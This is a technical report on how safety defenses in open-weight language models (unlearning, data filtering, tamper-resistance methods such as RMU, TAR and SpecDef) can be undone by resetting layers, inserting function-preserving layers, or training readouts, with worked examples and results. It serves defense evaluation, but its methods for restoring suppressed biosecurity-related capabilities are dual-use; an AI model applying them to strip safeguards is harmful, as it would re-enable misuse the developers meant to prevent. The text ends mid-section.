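# Recovering Suppressed Capabilities with Reset Layers, Added Modules and Readouts on Frozen Features

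## What is suppressed in an open-weight model, and which parts a user can replace

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download such a model, change it, and run it without the developer monitoring its use. Some developers therefore alter a model before release so that it no longer shows a hazardous ability, such as answering expert questions about dangerous pathogens. This report calls the altered model a defended model and the missing ability a suppressed capability, whether or not the weights still contain the basis for it.

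Most work on undoing these defenses concerns fine-tuning, which means training the whole model further on new examples. Someone who has the weights can also discard some of the model's layers and train replacements, insert new parts, or leave the model unchanged and train a small separate network on its internal activations.

The developer of an open-weight model has little control over which parts users replace. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user can switch off any filter outside the model, and that nobody can recall the copies once they have spread. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over three million monthly downloads when they wrote. Defenses that supervise later fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards need a provider who controls the training. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *TamperBench*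 that only defenses built in before release apply to open-weight models.

In the usual threat model, the defender can act only before publishing the weights. The attacker then sees every weight and picks the data, the training objective, the optimizer and the number of steps. The attacker wants a model that has the suppressed capability and still works in general, since a model that answers hazardous questions incoherently is of no use. Researchers normally also assume that the attacker does not use a large share of the computing power that the original training took, because with that much they could train their own model.

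### Layers, hidden states, head and gradient

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors, called hidden states, from the ones it receives. The models trained for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) have 6.9 billion weights, 32 layers, and hidden states of 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the head turns the final hidden state into one score for every possible next token. In an image classifier, the head gives one score per class instead.

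The head computes only one of many possible functions of a hidden state. Suppose a network's hidden states for cat pictures and dog pictures differ along a single direction, and someone sets the head's weights along that direction to zero. The outputs no longer distinguish cats from dogs, but the hidden states still differ, so a user could train a new head on them to recover the distinction.

Training works by measuring the error of the output, called the loss, and computing its gradient: how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. With h_k for the hidden state after layer k, θ_k for that layer's weights and n layers in total, the chain rule of calculus gives

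```
dLoss/dθ_k = dLoss/dh_n · dh_n/dh_(n-1) · ... · dh_(k+1)/dh_k · dh_k/dθ_k
```

The gradient that reaches layer k has passed back through the head and every layer above k, and each of them has multiplied it by some factor. If those factors are very small or very large, layer k trains badly no matter how good the data is. Freezing a layer holds its weights fixed, but the gradient still passes through it to the layers below.

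### Four ways of withholding a capability

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but does not remove what it knows, and the training is easy to undo. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. For every model, at least one attack raised a harmfulness score, measured from 0 to 1, above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general-knowledge test by at most a tenth.

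Unlearning aims at the knowledge itself: the developer trains a finished model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, however the user asks. A much-used method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced. It works on the hidden states at one chosen layer. The developer draws a random direction u, keeps it fixed, and minimizes a sum of two terms:

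```
forget term:  average of ‖h_new − c·u‖²      on hazardous text
retain term:  average of ‖h_new − h_old‖²    on ordinary text
total:        forget term + α · retain term
```

h_old and h_new are the hidden states before and after the change, c sets the length of the random vector, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. RMU turns the hidden state on hazardous text into a large, meaningless vector that the later layers cannot process, while leaving it roughly unchanged on ordinary text. Because only three layers change, the authors remark that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", although linear probes (single linear maps trained on the hidden states) did little better than guessing in their tests. They designed RMU for models behind a company's interface and leave relearning in open models to future work.

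Data filtering removes hazardous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list. Their strict filter dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training set. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which restored those it classified as harmless. The case for filtering this early rests on a suspicion that later changes to a model are superficial. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 passage quoted at the head of the paper, describe fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that persist and that a little relevant training revives. Filtered models withstood far longer fine-tuning than models defended after training, though they can still use hazardous material that a user pastes into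 the prompt.

In the remaining approach, fine-tuning resistance, the developer assumes that someone will train the released weights and tries to make that training slow, ineffective or damaging to the model. A developer can combine this approach with any of the others.

### What a WMDP score measures

Researchers mostly measure suppressed hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues did not want to publish hazardous information, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D its output head scores highest.

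Guessing on the 1,273 biology questions would score 25%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points, so luck could explain a score of 26% but not 31%. RMU lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on these questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by one point.

The meaning of that leftover 6% is less clear, because a model that doesn't know the answers can still score well above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. They also showed three language models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the total. Their own unfiltered model scored 73% on those 405 and 43% on the other 868. A new component trained on WMDP-style questions could therefore score far above chance by learning what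 correct options tend to look like, without learning any biology.

The benchmark also covers only factual knowledge. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. For a defended model, this inference is less reliable than inferring danger from a high score, because the score depends on the head's output. The cat-and-dog network above would fail its test for the same reason.

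### How developers train for fine-tuning resistance

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen of these defenses and sorted them by how they are supposed to make an attack fail. Anchoring keeps the model from learning the harmful task, so the attacker's loss stays high. Self-destruction lets the loss fall, but the model's general ability collapses with it.

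They also compared the training objectives and found four templates. In each, L_align is the ordinary loss for a model that refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones, L_c is the loss on general tasks, L_h is the loss on harmful answers, and θ stands for all the weights.

```
basin:       max over small δ of L_align(θ + δ)  +  λ·L_c(θ)
removal:     L_align(θ)  −  β·L_h(θ)  +  α·R_purge(θ)
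look-ahead:  L_align(θ)  +  λ·R(θ′),   where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)
coupling:    L_align(θ)  +  L_couple(θ)
```

The basin template requires good behavior to survive any small disturbance δ. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the hidden states during safety training. Removal targets the features that a harmful task would use. RepNoise does this by pushing hidden states on harmful text toward random noise. Basin and removal are both forms of anchoring. Coupling is the self-destruction approach. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient that improves harmful answers points against the gradient that improves general ability, so a training step that improves one worsens the other.

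Look-ahead can serve either aim. The developer simulates an attack, arrives at the attacked weights θ′, and penalizes whatever is undesirable there. CTRAP wants the attacked model to be broken, and trains it to print a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, wants it to be still ignorant. Its objective is

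```
minimize over θ:  λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))  +  λ_retain · L_retain(θ)
```

Training starts from a model that already has a conventional safeguard. In each round, the developer samples several fine-tuning attacks, runs each for 64 steps from the current weights, and evaluates the tamper-resistance loss L_TR on the result. Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect that result is impractical, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the gradient computed at the attacked weights to the weights from before the attack. A retain term keeps the model's text predictions and hidden states on harmless data close to their original values.

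The defense was sensitive to the choice of L_TR. Rewarding a high loss for the attacker produced a model on which that loss exploded for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then stayed low, so the defense covered only the beginning of the attack. Rewarding entropy instead, which means training the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, eventually produced a defense that held over the entire simulated run.

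Llama-3-8B defended with TAR had an average biology score of 31.3% across 28 fine-tuning attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. Under the same attacks, the average was 57.7% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR's average includes two attacks that it did not withstand, both of which trained only a small set of weights. The defense also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.9%.

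A longer attack is the simplest way to go beyond the conditions a defense was designed for. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defenses, not including TAR, against three full passes of the same harmful fine-tuning. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than it began.

### Resetting, adding and reading out

In TAR's objective, attack(θ) always starts from the released weights, with every layer in place, and changes them by gradient steps. A developer can simulate other attackers, and AntiDote does train against generated LoRA patches, which are small additions to frozen weight matrices. But the developer has to choose the simulated attacks before release, and the user can later choose a different one. Even small differences can matter. Zloczower and colleagues report that earlier work by Qi and colleagues overturned published conclusions about RepNoise and TAR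 by varying such things as the random seed, the learning-rate schedule and the data. Removing a layer is a much bigger change than using a new random seed, so a good record against ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that a defense will withstand layer removal.

The alternatives come down to three operations. In this four-layer toy network an asterisk marks weights that change during training.

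```
Ordinary fine-tuning
    layer 1* → layer 2* → layer 3* → layer 4* → head* → loss
    gradient: back through everything

Reset
    layer 1 → layer 2 → NEW layer 3* → NEW layer 4* → head* → loss
    gradient: back as far as layer 3

Add
    layer 1 → layer 2 → NEW module* → layer 3 → layer 4 → head → loss
    gradient: through head, layer 4 and layer 3, unchanged, to the module

Read out
    layer 1 → layer 2 → NEW readout* → loss
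    gradient: reaches the readout only
```

Resetting a layer (re-initialization) means replacing its trained weights with random ones and training it again, sometimes together with the rest of the model. This removes any obstacle the developer built into that layer, but it also removes any knowledge the layer held, which then has to be recovered from the other layers or the new training data.

Adding modules keeps all the original weights and puts new ones between or beside them, either as whole layers or as adapters, which are small trainable modules. LoRA is the best-known kind of adapter. The defended layers above the new weights remain in use, so both the training gradient and the activations that produce the answer must pass through them.

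A readout learns to predict answers directly from the frozen model's hidden states. It avoids basins and coupling traps because both concern changes to the released weights, which stay fixed here. Defenders can still interfere with a readout by altering the hidden states, as RMU and RepNoise do, because those states are its only inputs.

For any defended model, whether the knowledge is still inside and whether a new component can reach it are separate questions. A readout may fail because the knowledge is gone, because it survives in a form too complex for a simple map to extract, or because it is at a layer nobody tried. A readout may also succeed when the model lacks the knowledge, if the examples used to train the readout taught it the answers or patterns in the benchmark. Telling these cases apart takes a never-trained control, which is a comparison model that never saw the hazardous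 data but is fitted with the same new component and given the same training.

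## Resetting layers and training them again

Resetting layers was first used to attack watermarks, which are hidden behaviors that an owner adds to a network to prove where it came from if it is stolen. The owner wants the watermark to survive retraining. Attackers use the same tools on defended models, whose developers want a capability to stay absent after retraining.

Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, marked image classifiers by training them to give preset, randomly chosen labels to 100 abstract pictures. An unmarked ten-class model matches about 7 of those labels, and a marked one matches all 100. To find out whether a thief could train the mark away without spoiling the classifier, they defined four protocols:

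| Protocol | Last layer at the start | Weights that train |
|---|---|---|
| FTLL (fine-tune last layer) | as released | last layer |
| FTAL (fine-tune all layers) | as released | all |
| RTLL (re-train last layer) | fresh random weights | last layer |
| RTAL (re-train all layers) | fresh random weights | all |

Marks present from the start of training survived all four. Marks added to a finished model were weaker, and RTAL removed much of one on a 100-class dataset. This fits the suspicion that late training adds only a thin wrapper, although the evidence comes from small image classifiers.

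In a further test, Adi and colleagues took a marked ten-class model, reset its last layer, trained the whole network on a different image collection, and then put the old last layer back. The model still gave 72% of the abstract pictures their preset labels. The old layer was not part of the new training, so the layers below it must still have been producing hidden states it could use. Resetting the head can therefore leave much in place, including both useful features and obstacles a developer has built in.

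*SoK* (2021), a study of the robustness of image-classifier watermarks, notes that an attacker who resets the last layer can retrain the model on its own earlier predictions. Without a reset, the attacker needs true labels, because the gradients would otherwise be zero. For the usual classification loss, the gradient at each class score is the predicted probability minus the target, so it is zero when the target is whatever the model already predicts. A reset last layer makes different predictions, so the same images and labels now produce a gradient.

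### What a reset discards, and how gradients return

Suppose we reset layer 4 and the head of the four-layer toy network. This erases whatever they had learned, whether knowledge or an obstacle to using it. Layers 1 to 3 are unchanged, so they produce the same hidden state for a given input as before, including anything that the old layer 4 ignored or cancelled.

The outputs are noise at first. Once training starts, the gradient passes back through the reset layers. Their factors in the chain-rule product now depend on ordinary random weights instead of values the developer chose. If the old factors were close to zero, layers 1 to 3 now receive a usable gradient.

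Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network has two weights, a and b, and outputs abX. The input X is either −1 or 1, and the correct answer is X itself. Because X² is always 1, the squared loss and its gradients are

```
L      =  ½·(abX − X)²  =  ½·(ab − 1)²
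dL/da  =  b·(ab − 1)
dL/db  =  a·(ab − 1)
```

Both gradients are zero at (a, b) = (0, 0), so gradient descent never moves and the loss stays at ½. The network also outputs 0 for every input at (0, 1), but there dL/da = 1·(0 − 1) = −1. One step of size 1 raises a from 0 to 1, which makes the output X and the loss zero.

Rosati and colleagues compare the two settings as alternative results of unlearning and do not present either as a reset. But treat b as the head, replace it with a fresh random value r, and the first case turns into the second:

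```
released      (0, 0)    dL/da = 0·(0 − 1) = 0     stuck
b reset       (0, r)    dL/da = r·(0 − 1) = −r
one step on   (r, r)    output r²·X,  loss ½·(r² − 1)²
```

If r is 1, this is the one-step recovery. If r is 0.5, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.28 after one step and to 0.03 after two.

A reset helps only if it gives some trainable weight a nonzero gradient, as two changes to the example show. Suppose the user resets b but keeps a frozen at 0, as RTLL would. The hidden state aX is then zero for every input, so dL/db stays at zero and the new head learns nothing. Now suppose the model has a third weight, so that the output is abcX, and all three weights start at 0. Resetting c alone leaves all three gradients at zero, because each is a product that still contains a zero, so the user has to reset a second weight as well.

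No knowledge survived in this example. The released network's output carried no information about X, and the network learned the task from the new training examples. Quick recovery after a reset may therefore mean only that the gradients work again.

The effect on lower layers is useful in undefended models too. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (Zhou, Vani and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called RIFLE, which periodically re-initializes the last layer during fine-tuning. This improves the final model by meaningfully updating the low-level features in earlier layers.

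### Head resets against restricted image classifiers

The four protocols moved from watermarks to defenses through non-transferable learning, which trains a classifier to work on one kind of image and fail on another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, saw that if only the head caused the failure, a few labeled examples would be enough to repair it. Their objective therefore also changes the hidden states:

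```
loss = L_source − min(β, α · L_other · distance)
```

L_source is the loss on permitted images, and L_other is the loss on restricted ones. The distance term measures how far apart the hidden states of the two groups are, and β limits how much failure on restricted images can improve the training objective.

In one test, the restricted images were ordinary pictures with a faint patch added. Across eight datasets, the models classified 86% to 99% of the clean pictures correctly and 10% to 15% of the patched ones. After RTAL, accuracy on the patched pictures was still 9% to 16%. But this attacker trained on permitted images, whereas someone trying to recover a suppressed capability would normally train on examples of it.

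Deng and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker those examples in *SOPHON*, which presents a look-ahead defense like TAR. They started from a classifier for ten simple image classes and tried to make it useless for CIFAR-10, another set of ten classes. The defended model kept 96.2% accuracy on its original task. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent after one epoch (one pass over the training data) and after twenty.

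| Starting model | FTAL | RTAL | RTLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 42.8 → 84.8 | 43.1 → 85.1 | 13.5 → 44.5 |
| Non-transferable learning | 11.7 → 84.4 | 38.1 → 86.7 | 19.7 → 56.2 |
| SOPHON | 10.0 → 15.2 | 10.0 → 13.3 | 10.0 → 10.4 |

A new network trained from scratch went from 49.1% to 62.7%.

The middle row is closest to the two-weight example. Resetting the head made almost no difference to the undefended model's first-epoch accuracy, but it raised the non-transferable model's from 11.7% to 38.1%, which suggests that much of the initial obstacle was in the head. The advantage had nearly disappeared by the twentieth epoch, because ordinary fine-tuning also overcame the obstacle, but more slowly.

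SOPHON held up in all the reset tests. Because it withstood the head reset, its obstacle must have been at least partly in the layers below. It did not withstand a change of optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), which is a more ordinary change than a reset. With 50 epochs instead of 20, accuracy reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, both of which adapt their step sizes. Deng and colleagues point out that this took roughly ten times as many epochs as training from scratch and reached an accuracy 10 to 13 points higher.

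A later benchmark, *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), retested SOPHON and four other methods with a different network and a tenth of the training images. The figures are percentage accuracy on the restricted images.

| Defense | As released | FTAL | RTAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL (the 2021 method) | 9.9 | 17.6 | 37.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 8.8 | 15.9 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 53.3 | 10.4 |
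| SOPHON | 24.8 | 72.9 | 68.5 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 58.4 | 53.1 |

An undefended model scored 65.7% on these images without extra training, so SOPHON's protection was gone with or without a reset. The defense may have been weaker to begin with in this setup. The defended model's accuracy was only 69.5% on permitted images, compared with 88.2% for the undefended model, and was already above chance on restricted images. Training only a new head (RTLL) recovered little from any of the five.

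The effect of the reset varied by method. It more than doubled the recovered accuracy for the original 2021 method, lowered it by a few points for SOPHON and CUPI-domain, and made an otherwise successful attack on H-NTL fail. A plausible reason for the drops is that the new head has to learn from very few images while sending nearly random gradients into layers that already worked. An evaluator who tries only the reset could wrongly conclude that H-NTL is safe, and one who tries only ordinary fine-tuning would overestimate how well the original method protects a model.

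### Resetting in order to forget

Some unlearning methods also retrain a model's last layers, but to remove capabilities rather than recover them. EU-K (exact unlearning of the last K layers) re-initializes those layers, freezes the rest, and trains the new layers on data that leaves out the material to be forgotten. CF-K (catastrophic forgetting) also trains only the last K layers on the remaining data, but it starts from their existing weights and relies on further training to make the model forget the omitted material. A recovery attempt differs from EU-K mainly in the training data, since the user trains the new layers on the material that the developer would leave out.

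Both methods keep the early layers. Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested them on image models in *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, with K set to 5 and 10. Accuracy on the forgotten images stayed well above the level that other unlearning methods left. Changing only the later layers was not enough to make the models forget these images, even though Zuo and colleagues describe early layers as mainly extracting features such as color and shape, and later ones as recognizing objects. A likely reason is that the retrained layers still receive the same early features and can easily learn to use them much as before.

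High accuracy on forgotten images is weak evidence of retained memory, though. The images were a random sample from the same classes as the rest, so a model that had never seen them would also classify most of them correctly. Zuo and colleagues make this point and propose slightly altering the forgotten images to get a clearer signal. The comparison with other methods is more informative than the raw score.

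A reset seems to remove mostly the specialized part of what a network has learned. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, a tenth of which had random labels, until it matched every training label. They then re-initialized a random subset of the weights. Accuracy fell further on the mislabeled digits, which the network could only have memorized, than on the correctly labeled ones. It also fell further on hard examples than on easy ones.

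Their training method based on this idea, later-layer forgetting, repeatedly resets every layer from some depth upward and trains the network again. It beat ordinary training of the same total length on datasets with few images per class, but brought no significant gain on the larger CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets.

How well a reset recovers a suppressed capability depends largely on the kind of knowledge the capability needs. If it relies on general features in the early layers, a reset could remove the defense and leave most of those features intact. If it consists of specific facts memorized in the later layers, the reset destroys those too, and the user must supply them again as training data.

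### What a deeper reset costs

A user who resets more layers has a better chance of removing the obstacle but keeps less of the original model. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), an early proposal for fine-tuning resistance, offers a way to measure what is at stake:

```
head start = best score reached from the released weights
           − best score reached from random weights
```

Both scores use the same amount of data and the same search over training settings. Resetting every layer replaces the released weights with random ones, so the head start is zero by definition. This also limits what a defense can achieve, since the user can always train from scratch.

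The 2022 paper discusses resets as a possible counterattack. An attacker could re-initialize parts of the network, or even most of it, to escape the bad region the defense had created, but this would waste expensive pre-training. The paper makes this argument without any experiments on partial resets.

Its experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and short professional biographies. The developer wanted the model to keep recognizing a person's profession but to be no help in learning to identify gender. When fine-tuned to identify gender, the defended model did about as well as a randomly initialized one, whatever the amount of data. An attacker who reset the whole network would have gained little on that task and lost the model's ability to recognize professions.

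In Deng and colleagues' main experiment, the undefended model scored 84.8% after fine-tuning, 22 points above a model trained from scratch (62.7%). The SOPHON model scored 47 points below training from scratch after ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker limited to that kind of training would have done better to discard the weights and start over.

Rosati and colleagues found the opposite, also using BERT-Tiny. They removed a task from the model by altering its weights, then counted the training steps needed to relearn it. The altered model needed 252 steps on average, while a randomly initialized one still had not learned the task after 1,000. Resetting every layer would therefore have slowed relearning. Neither experiment tried resetting an intermediate number of layers, which might be worthwhile.

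Resetting layers leaves far more to retrain in a large language model than in an image classifier. A ten-class head on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has about 41,000 weights, and a user who wants new classes has to train a new head anyway. The *Deep Ignorance* models have hidden states of the same size, but each model's head scores about 50,000 possible tokens, so it has roughly 200 million weights, and every task the model performs depends on it. Each of the 32 layers below the head also has about 200 million weights. Resetting the top eight layers and the head would therefore randomize about 1.8 billion weights, a quarter of the model. The user would have to retrain them to produce ordinary text before the suppressed capability was of any use.

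### Defended language models

A limited search found no direct tests of layer resets on defended language models, apart from the fully random comparison models in the two BERT-tiny experiments. The image results are a poor substitute because those tests reset only the last layer of small classifiers, while unlearning methods such as RMU alter layers inside the network. CIFAR-10 results also can't show how much of a language model's factual knowledge would survive if its upper layers were reset.

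Existing studies come close to testing this but do not. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning all the weights, training LoRA adapters, and perturbing hidden states at five depths, but these attacks kept every original layer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, changed the "initialization" of defended models before fine-tuning them, but they did so by rescaling weights without changing the function the model computes, which discards nothing.

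One recent defense concentrates its obstacle in a single place, much like b in the two-weight example. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, insert a fixed layer after the last ordinary layer of a language model. For a hidden state h, written as a row of numbers, and a fixed matrix W, the new layer computes

```
output = ((hW)·hᵀ)·h
```

Every term in this layer's gradient contains either hW or hWᵀ. Huang and colleagues choose a symmetric W that makes both zero for the hidden states of known harmful examples, so training on those examples sends no gradient to the layers below. A second module undoes the layer's effect on the model's outputs. In practice, they block the gradient whenever a hidden state is within a threshold of the protected region.

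Across six combinations of model and dataset, the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release. But the threat model excludes deleting, bypassing, replacing or retraining the protected layer, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. It also assumes that the provider uses some further means to keep the layer in place, such as encrypting it or merging it with other computations. The results therefore apply only to users who do not alter or bypass that layer.

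## Inserting layers and rescaling weights without changing the model's outputs

A reset can destroy knowledge along with the obstacle that protects it. A function-preserving change avoids that risk. It alters a model's weights or layers so that every output stays the same, but the model responds differently to training. Take the two-weight network again, with output abX and correct answer X:

```
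weights (a, b)    output    dL/da = b·(ab − 1)    dL/db = a·(ab − 1)
(0.5, 1)          0.5·X     −0.5                  −0.25
(5, 0.1)          0.5·X     −0.05                 −2.5
```

If a model multiplies two weights a and b together, multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 doesn't change the output, but it makes the gradient for a ten times smaller and the gradient for b ten times larger. Developers can use such changes to make a released model hard to train, and users can use them to make it trainable again.

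### Curvature and the learning rate

In gradient descent, each step moves a weight by its gradient times a number called the learning rate. How large that number can be depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves. For a single weight w with loss ½·c·w², the curvature is c and the best value of w is 0. One step with learning rate η gives

```
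new w  =  w − η·c·w  =  (1 − ηc)·w
```

If η is 1/c, the weight reaches 0 in one step. If η is between 1/c and 2/c, each step overshoots 0 but leaves the weight closer to it than before. If η is above 2/c, each step leaves the weight farther from 0 than the last, and training diverges.

A model usually has one learning rate for all of its billions of weights. If one weight has curvature 10,000 and another has curvature 1, training is stable for the first only at rates below 0.0002. At a rate of 0.0001, the second moves a ten-thousandth of its remaining distance per step and takes about 6,900 steps to get halfway. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits how fast the whole model can learn, and if that curvature is high enough, the only stable rates are too small for the model to learn anything.

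Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, built a defense on this limit by raising the curvature. They rejected two other ways to slow training. One was to find a point where gradient descent gets stuck at a high loss, but such points are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The other was to move the weights far from any that perform the harmful task, but a pre-trained model is already close to good weights for most tasks.

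### How SpecDef makes training diverge

In a three-weight network with output abcX, the effect of a on the output is bcX, which changes at a rate of bX as c changes. Multiplying b by 1,000 makes this part of the curvature 1,000 times larger. The same holds for matrices, with b replaced by singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along particular directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature in the model is at least the largest singular value of a middle layer times terms from the surrounding layers. The bound is weak if those layers barely respond to the stretched direction, so stretching several directions in several layers helps.

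The SpecDef (spectral deformation) method runs once before release. Any matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect vectors and Σ holds the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few chosen layers by a factor α and inserts a linear layer after each one that divides the same directions by α.

```
original layer:    W  = U·Σ·Vᵀ
stretched layer:   W′ = U·Σ′·Vᵀ         largest singular values × α
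added layer:       C  = U·Σ·Σ′⁻¹·Uᵀ     same directions ÷ α
together:          C·W′ = U·Σ·Vᵀ = W
```

If W is the single number 3 and α is 1,000, then W′ is 3,000 and C is 0.001, so their product is still 3. But raising C by 0.001 doubles the output. For an input of 1 and a squared loss, the curvature with respect to C is 3,000², or 9 million, so training diverges at any learning rate above about 0.0000002, while many language models learn nothing at rates below 0.000001.

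The main test used a Llama-3.1-8B model whose score on the WMDP biology questions an unlearning method called ELM had lowered to 20.4%. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned it to relearn the material at five learning rates, stopping each run when the score passed 60% or when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the rate. With α at 10,000, every run had diverged by the first check, after ten steps, and scores stayed between 17% and 20%. Earlier defenses did much worse. TAR held the score at 31% for 510 steps at the lowest rate, but at the next rate up the score passed 60% in about 126 steps.

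Even with α at one billion, SpecDef changed scores on four general tests by no more than a point. It also withstood LoRA training of a 20-billion-parameter model once α was large enough.

Optimizers that estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to it did not get around the defense. The most successful, Muon, sometimes learned faster than normal at an α of 1,000, but all its runs diverged at 100,000. SpecDef also makes the curvature change quickly from one point to the next, so an estimate is soon out of date.

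Muon's faster learning at low α points to a weakness, which is that a small multiplier speeds up training by enlarging the gradients without causing divergence. Rosati and colleagues used a mild version of SpecDef to attack seven models with other defenses, at a learning rate where none of them had reached 60% after 510 steps. With this change, the RMU model reached 60% in about 23 steps and the RepNoise model in about 26. Some TAR runs diverged, and TAR's average final score was 51%. The undefended model also sped up, from 100 steps to 20, so the change does not target defenses specifically. But it nearly closed the gap between the undefended model and the RMU and RepNoise models, which suggests that those two defenses had mostly made the loss very flat in the directions that mattered.

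### Undoing the defense with more layers

The easiest way to undo SpecDef is to multiply C and W′, which gives the original W. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this but did not try to disguise the added layers, because they had a more general result that would apply even if the layers were disguised.

Suppose a user sees a network of n layers with enormous singular values and does not know what cancels them. Let M be the largest singular value anywhere in the network. The layer-injection theorem states that adding at most (k − 1)·n linear layers is enough to reduce the largest singular value to the k-th root of M without changing any output. The user replaces each matrix with k matrices that share the stretching equally. For M = 1,000,000 and k = 3:

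```
W  =  (U·Σ^⅓·Uᵀ) · (U·Σ^⅓·Uᵀ) · (U·Σ^⅓·Vᵀ)

1,000,000  =  100 · 100 · 100
```

Each Uᵀ cancels the U next to it, so the product is UΣVᵀ, the original matrix. The largest singular value in any one layer falls from 1,000,000 to 100. This takes two extra layers for each original one, or 20 for a ten-layer network. No other split into three matrices can lower the maximum further, because the largest singular values of the three matrices must multiply to at least 1,000,000 and so cannot all be below 100.

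Squaring M, the strength of the defense, only doubles the number of matrices the user needs. If the developer raises M from a million to a trillion, the user needs k = 6 instead of k = 3 to get back to 100.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on the ELM-unlearned Llama model with SpecDef applied to a single layer. The table gives the final WMDP biology score for each run that trained successfully.

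| Layers added | α = 1 | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| 1 | 62% | 62% | diverged | diverged |
| 2 | 64% | 61% | 60% | diverged |
| 3 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

One added layer was enough for the model to train at a multiplier α of 100,000, and three were needed at one billion. The results match the theorem closely. The k-th root of α, where k is the number of added layers plus one, was at most 316 in every defended run that trained and at least 1,000 in every run that diverged.

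The recovered scores are weak evidence of how much biology knowledge remained in the model after ELM. The same model also scored above 60% without SpecDef, so the added layers only restored its ability to be trained. Some or all of the knowledge behind the recovered scores may have come from the new training data.

### What the extra layers cost

A second experiment measured the cost when SpecDef covers every layer. It used SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model whose safeguard produces no text in response to a harmful request. Ten steps of fine-tuning normally remove that safeguard. Applying SpecDef everywhere increased the model from 360 million parameters to 876 million, and undoing it increased the model again:

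| Multiplier α | Growth in parameters needed to undo SpecDef |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | 10 times |

At the highest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These figures do not quite match the tenfold growth. The final model had 4.99 billion parameters, 5.7 times 876 million, and memory rose by the same factor. The tenfold figure may leave out parts that the user did not split, such as the head.

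The fully defended model needed more added layers than the Llama model at the same α. Rosati and colleagues explain that a network tolerates one or two fairly large singular values, but when every layer has them, they multiply and make the activations and gradients very large.

Whether this deters anyone depends on the size of the model. Many consumer graphics cards can hold 9.3 gigabytes. If the same ratios held for an 8-billion-parameter model, SpecDef would roughly double it to 16 billion and a sixfold expansion would take it to 96 billion. The weights alone would then fill about 190 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training would need more memory on top of that. A hobbyist with one graphics card would probably give up or choose another model, but a company or a government would not. The extra memory is also needed only temporarily, because the added layers have no nonlinear function between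 them and the user can multiply them back together after training to get a smaller model.

All of this assumes that the user cannot simply merge C and W′. For SpecDef as published, merging costs almost nothing.

### Which defenses the theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues conclude that any defense that works by making harmful training slow is vulnerable to layer injection. Both parts of their argument leave some room for doubt.

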